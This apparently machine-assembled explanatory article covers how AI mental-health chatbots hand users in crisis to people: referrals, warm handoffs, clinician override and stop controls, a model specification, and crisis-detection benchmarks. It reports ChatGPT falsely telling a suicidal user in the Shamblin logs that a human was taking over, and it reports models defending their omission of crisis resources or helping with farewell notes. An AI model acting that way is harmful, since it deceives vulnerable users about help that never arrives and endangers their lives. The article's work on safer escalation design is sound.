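# Human escalation and override in AI mental-health tools: pathways to a person and stop buttons

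## What counts as human escalation and override?

Human escalation is any step that moves a chatbot's conversation with someone in distress, or responsibility for that conversation, from the AI towards a person. Human override is the power of a clinician, the user or the provider to correct or stop the software. Either can happen without the other. For example, a chatbot can keep talking after it summons help, or stop without summoning anyone.

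These controls are needed because people already turn to chatbots during mental-health crises. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had done so, and interviewed 16 mental-health experts. Many respondents could not reach a professional or did not want to burden the people they knew. The experts considered human contact essential to getting through a crisis. The survey recruited through a mental-health charity's website and newsletter, so it cannot show how common the practice is. The paper also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

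### Three kinds of tool, and who is on duty

A clinical chatbot is one that its provider offers as mental-health care or self-help. The staffing behind these products varies a good deal. People monitored Therabot, a generative-AI therapy chatbot, during its clinical trial, as the researcher Nicholas Jacobson notes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. According to the same publication, if such software counts as therapy, human involvement would mean that a licensed clinician prescribes it, monitors whether it works and deals with any harm. The publication compares a product without that clinician to an over-the-counter remedy. A self-guided app may have nobody on duty, and its chat window can look much like that of an app with a clinical team.

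Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and JanitorAI, offer a continuing, human-like emotional relationship. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes such programs as operating as if they were a particular person or character. Users should not assume that a clinician follows the conversation, whatever the character claims to be. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that some of its bots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

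People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for all kinds of tasks, including emotional support. Ajmani and colleagues point out that the chatbots' makers did not design them for mental-health conversations. No counsellor takes part in these conversations. OpenAI employs a small team of trained reviewers who look at some conversations after automated systems flag them. The reviewers decide whether to send an alert, and the company does not describe them as talking to the user.

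The American Academy of Arts and Sciences suggests that an AI companion might need much less regulation and human oversight than a therapy tool, though safety concerns would remain. This distinction may be a sensible way to divide duties between companies, and the kind of tool does affect which laws apply. It is less useful in a crisis, because a person in danger needs the same help whichever app she is using.

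### Referral, and what a crisis line does

Ruth, an invented user, has talked to a chatbot most evenings since the spring. At 1:40 on a weekday morning, she writes that she cannot go on. What happens next depends on which controls the chatbot has.

The commonest is a referral: the software gives her a number, link or address and leaves the contact to her. In the United States the number is usually 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. A crisis line is a confidential service through which a person in acute distress can reach a trained listener, by phone, text or online chat, usually at any hour. (A "warm line" is something else. The American Psychiatric Association's *Warm Lines* describes a phone service, typically run by peers with their own experience of mental illness, for people who need to talk but are not in an emergency.)

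If Ruth calls 988, she hears a greeting and a short menu with options for veterans and Spanish speakers. If she chooses neither, the network uses her approximate location or area code to connect her to one of more than 200 local centres. If that centre cannot answer, her call goes to a national backup centre. A counsellor typically answers less than a minute after the menu, according to the *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and substance use. The counsellor asks whether she is safe, listens, and suggests sources of help near her. If she texts instead, she gets automated prompts first. The web chat starts with a brief survey.

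The counsellor can see her phone number, or her IP address if she uses the chat, but not her precise location. If there is an imminent risk to life that the counsellor cannot reduce during the conversation, they contact 911, which may ask the phone carrier or internet provider to locate her. SAMHSA says this happens with a small percentage of callers, many of whom consent.

All of that begins only if Ruth contacts the helpline. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says the company takes no part in the exchange with the helpline and does not send it conversations or let its counsellors see the user's account, so Ruth would have to start her story again with a stranger. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told CrisisTalk that a chatbot's usual answer to a suicidal user amounts to "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else."

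Displaying a crisis number does not guarantee that the user reaches a person. The number may be wrong for the user's country, which is why Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* includes correct local emergency numbers among the minimum requirements for any chatbot offered as crisis support. Users may also not use the number. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people used a hotline when a website showed it to them out of context. Those who do contact the line may have to wait. The US Government Accountability Office found that 988's answer rate for calls rose between July 2022 and September 2025, while its answer rates for texts and chats fluctuated, as did the average time to answer. The text and chat figures matter here because someone who has been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to type to the crisis line too.

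Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, which tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI from a teenager's point of view, criticises these products for ending replies with follow-up questions that prolong the exchange instead of handing the user to human care. Such questions encourage the user to keep talking to the chatbot, which works against any referral earlier in the same message.

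### Bringing the person to the user

In a warm handoff, somebody connects Ruth directly to a person who is ready to take over and knows why. The term comes from health care. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Optimizing Handoffs for In-person and Virtual Services* (2023) describes one provider introducing the client to another, live, with everyone present. In the call-centre version described in the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Consult Call* (2023), the first agent puts the caller on hold, phones a second agent, explains the case, and then transfers the call. The caller cannot hear what the agents say about her, so she cannot correct it as she could in the health-care version.

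Emergency services also use warm handoffs. The *9-1-1 9-8-8 Transfer Document* from Cal OES, California's emergency-services office, lets a 911 dispatcher attempt a warm handoff to 988 when feasible and pass on relevant information about the caller. It also instructs the dispatcher to tell callers that they can contact 988 themselves if the line drops, so they still have a referral if the handoff fails. For Ruth, a warm handoff would mean that a counsellor joins by chat or phone, already knowing that she has written that she cannot go on, and that the chatbot stays until the counsellor has replied.

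In a staff takeover, a person replaces the AI inside the same conversation, with the earlier messages still on the screen. The provider needs somebody suitable on shift at 1:40 in the morning. The interface also needs to make the change of speaker obvious, since Ruth has no other way to tell a person's typing from the software's.

A chatbot can easily appear to hand a conversation to a person without doing so, and a lawsuit against OpenAI shows the danger. Zane Shamblin, aged 23, died by suicide in July 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, a CNN investigation by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, reports from the chat logs that earlier that month ChatGPT had told him a human was taking over. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT replied that it could not and that the message "pops up automatically". A similar announcement appeared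 on the night he died. His parents' complaint states that ChatGPT does not appear to offer any such feature. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings, and the case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page from Tech Justice Law, lawyers for the family. No court has ruled on the allegations in these accounts. A chatbot's explanation of how it works is also poor evidence, but in the logs as CNN reports them, no person joins the conversation after ChatGPT promises one.

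A button marked "talk to a human" can fail in the same way. It may lead to a counsellor, but it may also lead to a queue, an office-hours contact form, or the same hotline numbers that Ruth has already seen. It may also reach a person who cannot help. OpenAI, for example, states that its support staff handle account and product questions and do not give mental-health guidance. The button should be judged by whether a person who can help replies to Ruth, and how soon, rather than by its label.

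A third-party alert is a message about the user's risk, sent to a relative, friend, guardian or emergency service outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version for adults. Suppose Ruth has named her sister in the settings, and her sister accepted the invitation within the required week. If automated monitoring flags a message from Ruth as a possible serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells Ruth that it may notify her sister and suggests ways Ruth could start a conversation with her sister herself. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, her sister receives a short notice that self-harm has come up in a worrying way, with no transcript or details of the chat. Her sister may be asleep when the notice arrives, and the arrangement does not make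 her a counsellor. Ruth can keep talking to ChatGPT throughout.

### Correcting the AI, and stopping it

Clinician override is a clinician's power to correct, block or replace the AI's responses or decisions. It requires a clinical tool with a clinician attached. Jacobson, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, writes that the clinician can review interactions, step in during a crisis, correct the AI's errors and fit its findings into the patient's wider care. He says the main drawback of this oversight is the cost of maintaining it. In Ruth's case, the clinician might see that the software has rated her message as ordinary low mood, change the rating and phone her. If the clinician doesn't read the log until nine the next morning, they can still do this, but more than seven hours late.

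With a user exit, Ruth herself ends or pauses the AI's part in the conversation. No one else finds out unless the provider has linked the exit to some form of escalation. A prompt to take a break, which ChatGPT may show after extended use, is weaker because the AI continues if she ignores it.

In a service suspension, the provider or a regulator halts the tool, or one of its functions, for all or many users, perhaps because an update has started to produce dangerous replies. Ruth would find the app unavailable for reasons unrelated to anything she had written, and so would every other user who relied on it that night.

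Some proposals fall between these last two. Kuznia and colleagues report that the Shamblin family has asked the court to make OpenAI program ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses suicide or self-harm. The software would stop the conversation itself, without the user asking, and only for that user. If Ruth wrote that she cannot go on, her conversation would end without connecting her to a person, unless the software also escalated it.

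The table compares the controls as they would apply to her. "Responsible" here refers to the person or body expected to act next, who may not be the one legally liable.

| Control | Who starts it | Who speaks with Ruth next | Who newly learns of the risk | Who is responsible | Does the AI go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Software, or Ruth by asking | The AI, until she contacts the service | Nobody, until she does | No change | Yes |
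| Warm handoff | Ruth, software or staff | The receiving counsellor | The counsellor | The counsellor, after accepting | Until the counsellor replies |
| Staff takeover | Staff, often after a request or a flag | A staff member, in the same chat | That staff member | The provider's staff | No, or only in the background |
| Clinician override | Clinician | The corrected AI, or the clinician | The clinician | The clinician | Only as the clinician allows |
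| Third-party alert | Software or staff | The AI, and perhaps the person alerted | Relative, friend, guardian or emergency service | Unclear for a relative or friend | Usually |
| User exit | Ruth | Nobody | Nobody | No change | No, for her |
| Service suspension | Provider or regulator | Nobody, unless the provider arranges cover | Nobody | The provider | No, for all or many users |

### In the loop and on the loop

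Discussions of these controls often use the phrase "human in the loop", which strictly means that a person approves each step before it takes effect. For example, a clinician might have to approve every chatbot reply before it is sent. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A chatbot might answer a user immediately while a clinician watches a dashboard of flagged conversations, so the protection depends on whether the clinician notices a problem in time.

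In practice, people use these terms much more loosely. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to control engineering of the 1950s, particularly missile fire control, where engineers treated the human as a component whose behaviour they wanted to keep as simple as possible. They found that the phrase had since gained about ten other meanings, including training an algorithm and being involved in some way. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI officially defined it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. The group defined "on the loop" as monitoring the system in operation and intervening while developers design it, which is not quite the everyday sense. It also defined a third term, "human in command", as the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it. Service suspension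 fits best under "human in command".

The term "human in the loop" is used loosely in mental health too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences applies it to a licensed clinician who prescribes the tool, monitors it and manages harm. These duties don't require approving individual replies, so on the strict definitions the clinician is on the loop. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the same publication, would match the amount of supervision to the task, with little for booking a follow-up appointment and a great deal for a definitive diagnosis. A single product can also mix the arrangements. OpenAI has a trained person review every Trusted Contact notification before it goes out, so there is a human in the loop for the message to Ruth's sister, but no one approves ChatGPT's replies to Ruth.

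## How is a conversation handed to a person?

Suppose the chatbot Ruth is writing to at 1:40 does have a counsellor available. Before the counsellor can reply, the software has to detect that Ruth needs someone, check with her, tell her what will happen, choose the right person and pass on what she has said. The counsellor then has to accept. The chatbot has to tell Ruth something while she waits, and it needs a fallback in case nobody accepts. Afterwards, somebody has to follow up and keep a record. If any of these steps fails, the chatbot may promise Ruth help that never comes.

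### What published designs leave out

Few published designs spell these steps out. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 sources on AI tools for early support after sexual or domestic violence, where people also disclose painful things to software because trained staff are scarce. The sources covered tools such as chatbots for survivors, software that looks for signs of abuse in emergency-department notes, and legal-advice tools. They often mentioned escalation to a person, but none specified it in testable form, with defined triggers, time limits, fallback behaviour and a way of handling failures. None reported a pilot in a working service with documented handovers. The reviewers did not search hotline manuals or other operational documents, so some services may have good procedures that were never published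 in a journal.

Mental-health chatbots look little better. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built tools and found that crisis protocols varied widely. The most common approach was to direct the user to emergency services or a helpline, which is only a referral. Several studies described only a general instruction to seek help elsewhere. One chatbot, Clare R, also blocked further use of the app when it detected a safety concern. The reviewers consider this a stronger protocol, but it still doesn't connect the user to a person.

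In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised all the chatbot's replies and stepped in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice. This is clinician override rather than a handoff. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that manually reviewing every interaction could work at scale. Their review under-represents commercial products, whose makers may have unpublished safeguards.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, lists two basic questions as unresolved: how a transfer to a crisis counsellor should start, and what to do when no counsellor is available. It also includes the benefit of warm handoffs from chatbots among its research questions. The requirements for each step therefore currently rest mostly on reasoning about how handoffs go wrong, along with a few published proposals and one procedure that a hospital has used.

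### What should start a handoff

A handoff can start when the user asks for a person, the software detects risk, or the conversation reaches a topic the tool should not handle.

An explicit request for a person should work without any risk score. Ruth may have typed nothing alarming because she would rather tell a person. Risk detection misses some crises, so a tool that requires a minimum score would refuse some people in crisis who ask for a person. A threshold also gives users a reason to exaggerate, since those who want a person will learn which sentences get them one. And people have good reasons to want a human that are unrelated to danger, such as a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding them.

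The main objection is the load on staff. Bailo and colleagues warn that mistaken or malicious escalations can overload them and leave fewer available for the people at highest risk. A service can reasonably use a risk score to decide who goes first, but it should not use the score to decide whether someone reaches a person at all. Somebody who wants to discuss a bad week might get an appointment for the morning, as long as the chatbot says so plainly.

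When a handoff fails, it is usually because the chatbot answers a request for a person with sympathy and another question. To test for this, the provider can write a hundred requests in different words, some misspelled and none mentioning risk, and check that each one opens a handoff in the very next reply. A permanent button also helps. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) worked with seven psychologists and ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder to develop a chatbot for people awaiting eating-disorder treatment. The prototype kept a "get urgent help" option available throughout, which one of the psychologists specifically praised.

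Risk triggers should work even when the user doesn't ask for help. People who confide in a chatbot to avoid burdening anyone may never press a button that summons a stranger, and others don't recognise how much danger they are in. Liu and Liu (2026) make a similar argument about medication in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*. They favour writing escalation triggers into the system in advance, because users may not know when a question goes beyond what they can safely manage alone. The argument seems even stronger for suicidal crises, when hopelessness can make asking for help seem pointless.

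*A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* proposes that when the software detects acute risk, it should bypass the language model and send the user to emergency services. Bypassing the model is sensible, since it might otherwise just carry on talking, but sending everyone to emergency services is crude, because many people who express suicidal thoughts need a counsellor rather than an ambulance. The test for this trigger is a set of scripted conversations in which the danger emerges indirectly and the user never asks for help. The provider should publish how many the software misses.

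When a chatbot declines a question outside its scope, it also needs to tell the user where to take it. If Ruth asks whether to stop taking her antidepressant, "consult a professional" doesn't tell her whom to contact. Liu and Liu suggest splitting the reply when a message mixes permitted and restricted requests, so that the chatbot might discuss sleep habits while sending the medication question to a clinician. They caution that the restricted information can still influence the permitted part of the answer. A provider can list the topics its chatbot must not handle and assign each one a destination, such as the prescriber's message line. It can then test the chatbot on every topic to check that it offers that destination and withholds individual advice.

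### Checking with her, and telling her who is coming

A short check lets Ruth correct a misunderstanding and say what she wants, but it causes problems if she has to pass it to reach a person. If the chatbot asks "Are you in crisis?" and drops the matter when she answers "no", a risk trigger that should work without her request ends up depending on it. A long questionnaire can also keep her from reaching a person, because she may give up halfway through. Liu and Liu would not allow a consent prompt before crisis support.

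The check should therefore affect only what kind of help she gets, not whether someone looks at her case. After a "no", a clinician might read the flagged message before deciding whether to join, while the helpline number and the request button stay on the screen. Testers can answer "no", answer vaguely or stop typing, and see whether the flag reaches a clinician each time.

Reading Ruth's messages after she has declined help is intrusive, so the chatbot should warn her about this before she confides anything. Participants in workshops run by Sharp and colleagues wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it would alert others, such as the user's doctor, if it found a risk. The chatbot should tell Ruth again when the handoff begins. She needs to know who will join and in what role, whether they will see a summary or months of messages, and what they may do, including whether they can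 call 911 without her agreement.

The notice "A member of our team will be with you shortly" omits who will join, what that person will see and what they may do. Ruth could reasonably expect a counsellor when the person joining is a content moderator. The provider can test a notice by showing it to users and asking them those three things. Because users can understand a notice that is false, the provider should also compare it with the staff's actual permissions.

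### Finding the right person

Routing must account for place, language, age and urgency. Software that guesses location from an internet address can be wrong about a traveller, so it should ask users where they are. A chatbot may converse fluently in a language that nobody on the staff speaks, and users may then disclose something that no staff member can follow up. A 15-year-old may need a counsellor trained to work with adolescents, and different rules about involving parents may apply. A billing complaint can wait, but someone in immediate danger needs emergency help.

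Liu and Liu call for chatbots to support the languages common among their users and to adapt to their cultures as well as translate, though they do not say how a handoff should do this. In practice, the provider needs to keep a list of destinations for every combination of place, language, age group and urgency that it claims to serve. Staff need to contact each destination regularly to confirm that somebody suitable answers. If a combination has no destination, the chatbot should tell the user before they start to confide in it.

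Bailo and colleagues point out that an abusive partner may monitor a survivor's phone, so a notification or a visible trace of the conversation can lead to retaliation. Before anyone calls Ruth back, the chatbot should ask whether it is safe to phone her, and on which number.

### What to pass on, and who has accepted it

A summary of the conversation means Ruth doesn't have to tell her story twice. Bailo and colleagues propose a summary that the survivor controls, and suggest that services measure both how complete it is and how much control the user had. They also worry that an efficient system might rush people into disclosing more than they are ready to, to fill in the form.

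AI-written summaries can leave out something important or add something the user never said. Liu and Liu cite an evaluation that found invented content in 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. They note that these figures come from structured summarising tasks and may not apply to open conversation. Errors could easily be more common in summaries of rambling chats.

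Ruth should therefore see the summary, edit it and choose whether to send it. It should quote the statement that raised concern in her own words. If she refuses to send the summary, the handoff should go ahead without it. If she may be in immediate danger and stops responding, the service can pass on the minimum information it told her at the start that it might share, such as the worrying message, its time and a way to reach her. Clinicians can test the summaries by comparing a sample with the full conversations and counting the risk statements left out and the details made up. They should also check that staff received nothing the user had deleted.

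Next, a particular person has to accept the case. If an alert goes to a shared inbox, everyone who sees it may assume that a colleague is dealing with it, and the software may record a successful escalation just because it sent a message. Sharp and colleagues' prototype could alert the user's treating doctor. This is useful for later care, but the doctor may be asleep when the alert arrives and unable to accept the case until morning.

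A log must record the name of the person who accepts the conversation, when they accept it and when they first reply to Ruth. Until somebody accepts, a designated person at the provider should remain responsible. Unannounced drills with a test account can show whether this happens. Bailo and colleagues suggest measuring the median time from the user's first contact to a successful handover, separately for different hours and triggers. But Ruth has used the chatbot since spring, so the measurement should start at her request for a person or the first sign of crisis. Otherwise, months of ordinary conversation would count as waiting.

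### While she waits, and when nobody answers

The worst thing a chatbot can do during the wait is falsely claim that a person has arrived, as ChatGPT appears to have done in the Shamblin logs. Language models generate plausible text, so one may write "a counsellor is joining now" whether or not it is true. Ordinary software connected to the staff system should therefore supply any statement about the handoff, using fixed wording such as "I have alerted the on-call counsellor. Nobody has accepted yet. You can call or text 988 now." The chatbot can still respond to what Ruth writes, but it should not raise new, painful subjects that she will have to go over again with the counsellor.

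To test whether the tool falsely promises human help, the provider can disconnect the staff system, run many conversations and check that none of them claims a person is present or on the way. The tool should also update its status message as the situation changes, because a user who still sees "connecting" after ten minutes has no reason to try another route.

A service should plan for times when no person is available, since they are a normal part of running it. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 prospective study, gives some idea of the demand. Among 650 users of a generative mental-health chatbot who already had clinical symptoms, 133 screened positive for suicide risk. Over 30 days, further alerts from conversations and depression questionnaires brought the number with at least one alert to 172, or 26.5%. An alert is not necessarily an emergency,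 and the study reported that its procedure was feasible. Even so, a provider that expects one or two alerts a month could be badly short of staff.

Bailo and colleagues recommend a maximum time in automated mode and a defined response when no human is available. The service could reasonably try a second clinician first, then contact a partner crisis line itself and offer to connect Ruth. If that fails too, the chatbot should tell her that it could not reach anyone, show numbers she can call with one tap, and say when the clinic will phone her. Emergency numbers should be visible from the start so that she does not have to wait for the other attempts to fail.

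The fallback must also work without the component that has broken. If the alert server is down, a page of crisis numbers stored on the same server won't load, so the app should keep a copy on the phone. The provider can rehearse what happens when nobody accepts the conversation, the network goes down, or the partner line is busy. These rehearsals should take place at night and on a public holiday as well as on a weekday afternoon.

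Designers disagree about whether the conversation should stay open. The eating-disorder prototype could end the session when it detected medical or psychiatric risk and tell the user to go to an emergency department. One psychologist in the workshops approved, seeing no point in continuing the chat with someone who had symptoms. Ending the session conveys urgency and prevents the chatbot from giving a harmful answer. But the workshop participants were psychologists and people who had been in recovery for at least two years, so their views do not show how someone in a crisis would react.

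Liu and Liu argue that providers must not lock users out without giving them alternative crisis resources. At 1:40 Ruth may have nobody else to write to. It is probably better to stop the therapy exercises and open-ended chat but keep a screen where she can see the status of the handoff, write to the staff and reach a crisis line.

### Follow-up and record

After a counsellor has a good conversation with Ruth and closes the chat, the chatbot may greet her the next evening as if nothing had happened. If the service referred her elsewhere, perhaps nobody will know whether she got there. Before closing the case, the person who accepted it should therefore schedule the next contact and name who will make it.

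The record should show what started the handoff, what the chatbot told Ruth, who accepted and when, and what happened next. It should include failed attempts, since a log of only completed handoffs will make almost any service look good. Bailo and colleagues want enough detail to review an incident while storing as little as possible. Liu and Liu would keep crisis-related content only as long as a safety audit, an authorised review or the law requires. Someone who was not involved in the handoffs can test the record by picking cases at random, trying to reconstruct each one, and checking whether the promised follow-up took place.

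### Woebot's trial with adolescents

One of the most detailed published handover procedures comes from a trial of W-GenZD, a version of the Woebot app for 13- to 17-year-olds. Woebot is a chatbot that guides users through self-help exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for the trial at a children's hospital in the southeastern United States. Its authors include staff from the hospital and from Woebot Health, the app's maker.

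The planned procedure began with an algorithm that compared what the adolescent typed with a prepared list of worrying words and phrases. If it found a match, Woebot reminded the adolescent that it was not a crisis service, offered helplines and asked them to confirm the concern. If they did, Woebot would tell them that someone on the hospital's care team would be notified, and then send a secure alert to clinicians on call day and night. A licensed clinician would contact the adolescent, assess their safety and refer them to emergency services if necessary. The hospital would log the decision.

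The protocol covers much of the handoff, including telling the user about it and sending them to a service staffed at all hours. But it sets no time limit for the clinician's call and does not say what happens if the clinician does not respond.

Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) published the results under the same main title. The trial randomised 141 adolescents, 71 of them to four weeks with the app. According to the paper, the app asked flagged adolescents whether they were in crisis and alerted the clinicians if they answered "yes". The clinicians then contacted the caregiver, whereas the protocol had them contact the adolescent. Families knew about the alerts and had agreed to them, but "the hospital's care team will be notified" is an incomplete notice if the clinicians then call a parent, particularly for an adolescent whose trouble is at home.

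Free-text messages triggered the safety procedure three times. One adolescent wanted help for a friend, another was asking about the gift card for completing the study's assessments, and a third had written about "dyed" hair. These look like false positives, since the software raised an alarm and nobody appears to have been in crisis, though Gleason and colleagues describe the "small number of false-negative results" as reassuring. They report that all three messages prompted the safety procedures as planned, but do not explain how the message about hair got past the crisis question or how quickly a clinician called.

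The trial shows that a chatbot's alert can reach hospital staff and that the staff act on it. It provides little evidence about what happens in a real crisis, because none seems to have come through the app. The trial made a crisis less likely by excluding anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had attempted suicide or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

Two adolescents in the app group had adverse events, worsening anxiety in one and intrusive thoughts in the other. Staff learned of both when they phoned the parents at week eight. The adolescents had lost access to the app four weeks earlier, so it isn't clear that the software missed anything, but the events show the value of a scheduled call that doesn't depend on an alert.

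The confirmation step is harder to judge. A word list that flags a mention of hair dye needs a filter, but a frightened 14-year-old who doesn't want anyone to call a parent can answer "no" and then receive only the list of helplines. If those three messages were the only ones flagged in four weeks, clinicians could easily have read every flagged message, whatever the adolescent answered.

### A specification for an invented service

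Larkfield is an imaginary clinical chatbot that a community clinic offers in English and Spanish to its adult patients in one US state. The clinic has one clinician and one backup on call overnight, and an agreement with a local crisis centre. The times and pass marks below are examples, and a real service would set its own.

| Step | What Larkfield does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accepts requests by button or in typed words. Risk flags and listed topics work separately. | All of 100 requests without risk content open a handoff in the next reply. The clinic publishes how many of 40 scripted crises it missed. |
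| Check | Alerts the clinician to a risk flag at once, and asks the patient whether she wants someone to join. A "no" means that the clinician reads the flagged message first. | Testers say no, answer vaguely or go silent. The clinician gets the flag every time. |
| Notice | States the clinician's role, what they will read and when they may call 911. | Nine in ten patients can repeat all three points. |
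| Routing | Confirms location, language and whether it is safe to phone. | Staff contact every destination monthly, in both languages. |
| Summary | Shows at most five lines, with the worrying statement in the patient's words. She may edit or refuse it. | Two clinicians compare 50 summaries with the chats and find no missing risk statement. |
| Acceptance | Gives the clinician three minutes to accept, then the backup three. | The log shows a name, an acceptance time and a first reply. |
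| Wait | Updates fixed wording every minute, with 988 and 911 always visible. | With the staff system off, no test chat claims that a person is coming. |
| Fallback | After six minutes, calls the crisis centre and offers to connect the patient. If that fails, tells her so and promises a call by 9 a.m. | Night drills with nobody accepting, and with the alert server down. |
| Follow-up | The clinician who accepted sets a next contact within 24 hours. If nobody accepted, the day supervisor does. | An outsider can reconstruct 20 random cases, failures included. |

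If Ruth wrote to Larkfield at 1:40 and both clinicians slept through the alert, the crisis centre's phone would ring at 1:46. By then she would have had the 988 number in front of her for six minutes, and she would have seen several accurate messages that nobody had accepted yet.

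## How reliably do chatbots recognise that a person is needed?

Larkfield's clinicians could accept every alert within a minute and still miss Ruth, because they get no alert if she doesn't press the button and the software classifies "I can't go on" as ordinary tiredness.

A chatbot has to detect that a user may be at risk, judge how urgent the risk is, and respond by referring the user to help or bringing in a person. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, it may detect that a user is suicidal but treat a plan for tonight like a passing thought, or it may identify the danger but reply only with sympathy. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately, with one task for the type of crisis, another for its severity and a third for the response. Many other tests combine them in a single score, so a reported "failure" could be a failure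 at any of the three.

### What the 35% in DistressBench refers to

In October 2026, TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported early results from a test by the AI company Scale AI. According to the article's summary, chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reported that in about 35% of test dialogues, the models noticed distress but offered no useful resources, such as a crisis line. Scale AI's own paper reports a milder result than this coverage does.

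*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 general-purpose models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation. Of the conversations, 299 contain one user message, and nearly all the others contain three. Each has a checklist of about ten things that the final reply should do, such as naming 988. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then rewrote them heavily. Three AI judges applied the checklists to the models' replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with the clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

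The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for giving resources, weighted by importance. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it still missed at least one resource action that the clinician had specified.

Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is representative, the model offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which it fully recognised the crisis, although a third had incomplete replies.

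Even so, in 18% of the sample the final reply contained no route to help, sometimes because the model had mentioned one earlier and then dropped it. The routes that did appear were only referrals, because the test assessed what the models wrote and gave them no way to bring anyone in. The best model missed a resource action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the worst in 69.6%. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria, yet it was also one of the three judges. However, a panel of three different models produced a similar overall gap of 37.3%.

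The omissions don't seem to come mainly from inability. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own inadequate replies beside replies that met the missed criterion. The models could usually identify the adequate reply when they were shown the criterion, but tended to prefer their own when they weren't. When the missing item was a resource, their explanations included a defence of the omission in 39.4% of cases. Some of those omissions may be reasonable, and the researchers leave it to clinicians to decide which standard is right.

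A high score may not mean a better reply for Ruth, either. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist, but somebody in crisis at 1:40 in the morning may not read as far as a phone number in the sixth paragraph. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model. After a statistical adjustment for length, the leading model fell from first place to seventh.

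### Plain statements and hints

General-purpose chatbots now rarely miss risk altogether in tests of this kind. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked VERA-MH, an automated safety test developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. AI models played users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated every conversation and recorded a failure to flag risk in only 1.5% of their ratings.

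In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, ChatGPT now consistently points these users towards friends, family or outside support, while the Chinese models in the test rarely directed anyone to a person.

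Chatbots have trouble recognising distress when it is part of a request for something else. Transluce found that models still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide, and Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most were also too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. For example, if a user asks for help wording a goodbye letter, the model may just edit it.

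Chatbots also have trouble when risk emerges gradually. The company Mpathic tested six major models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios reported in May 2026 that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over the conversation. The average score on DistressBench was also lower for conversations of several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%). Its longer conversations may just have been harder, so the difference does not prove that models get worse as a conversation continues.

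### Judging how urgent it is

A chatbot usually has to ask questions to find out how much danger a user is in. In the VERA-MH study, 53.3% of the clinicians' ratings recorded a potentially harmful failure to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The chatbots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but when they didn't ask, they had little basis for choosing between suggesting a therapist and urging the user to contact the 988 crisis line right away.

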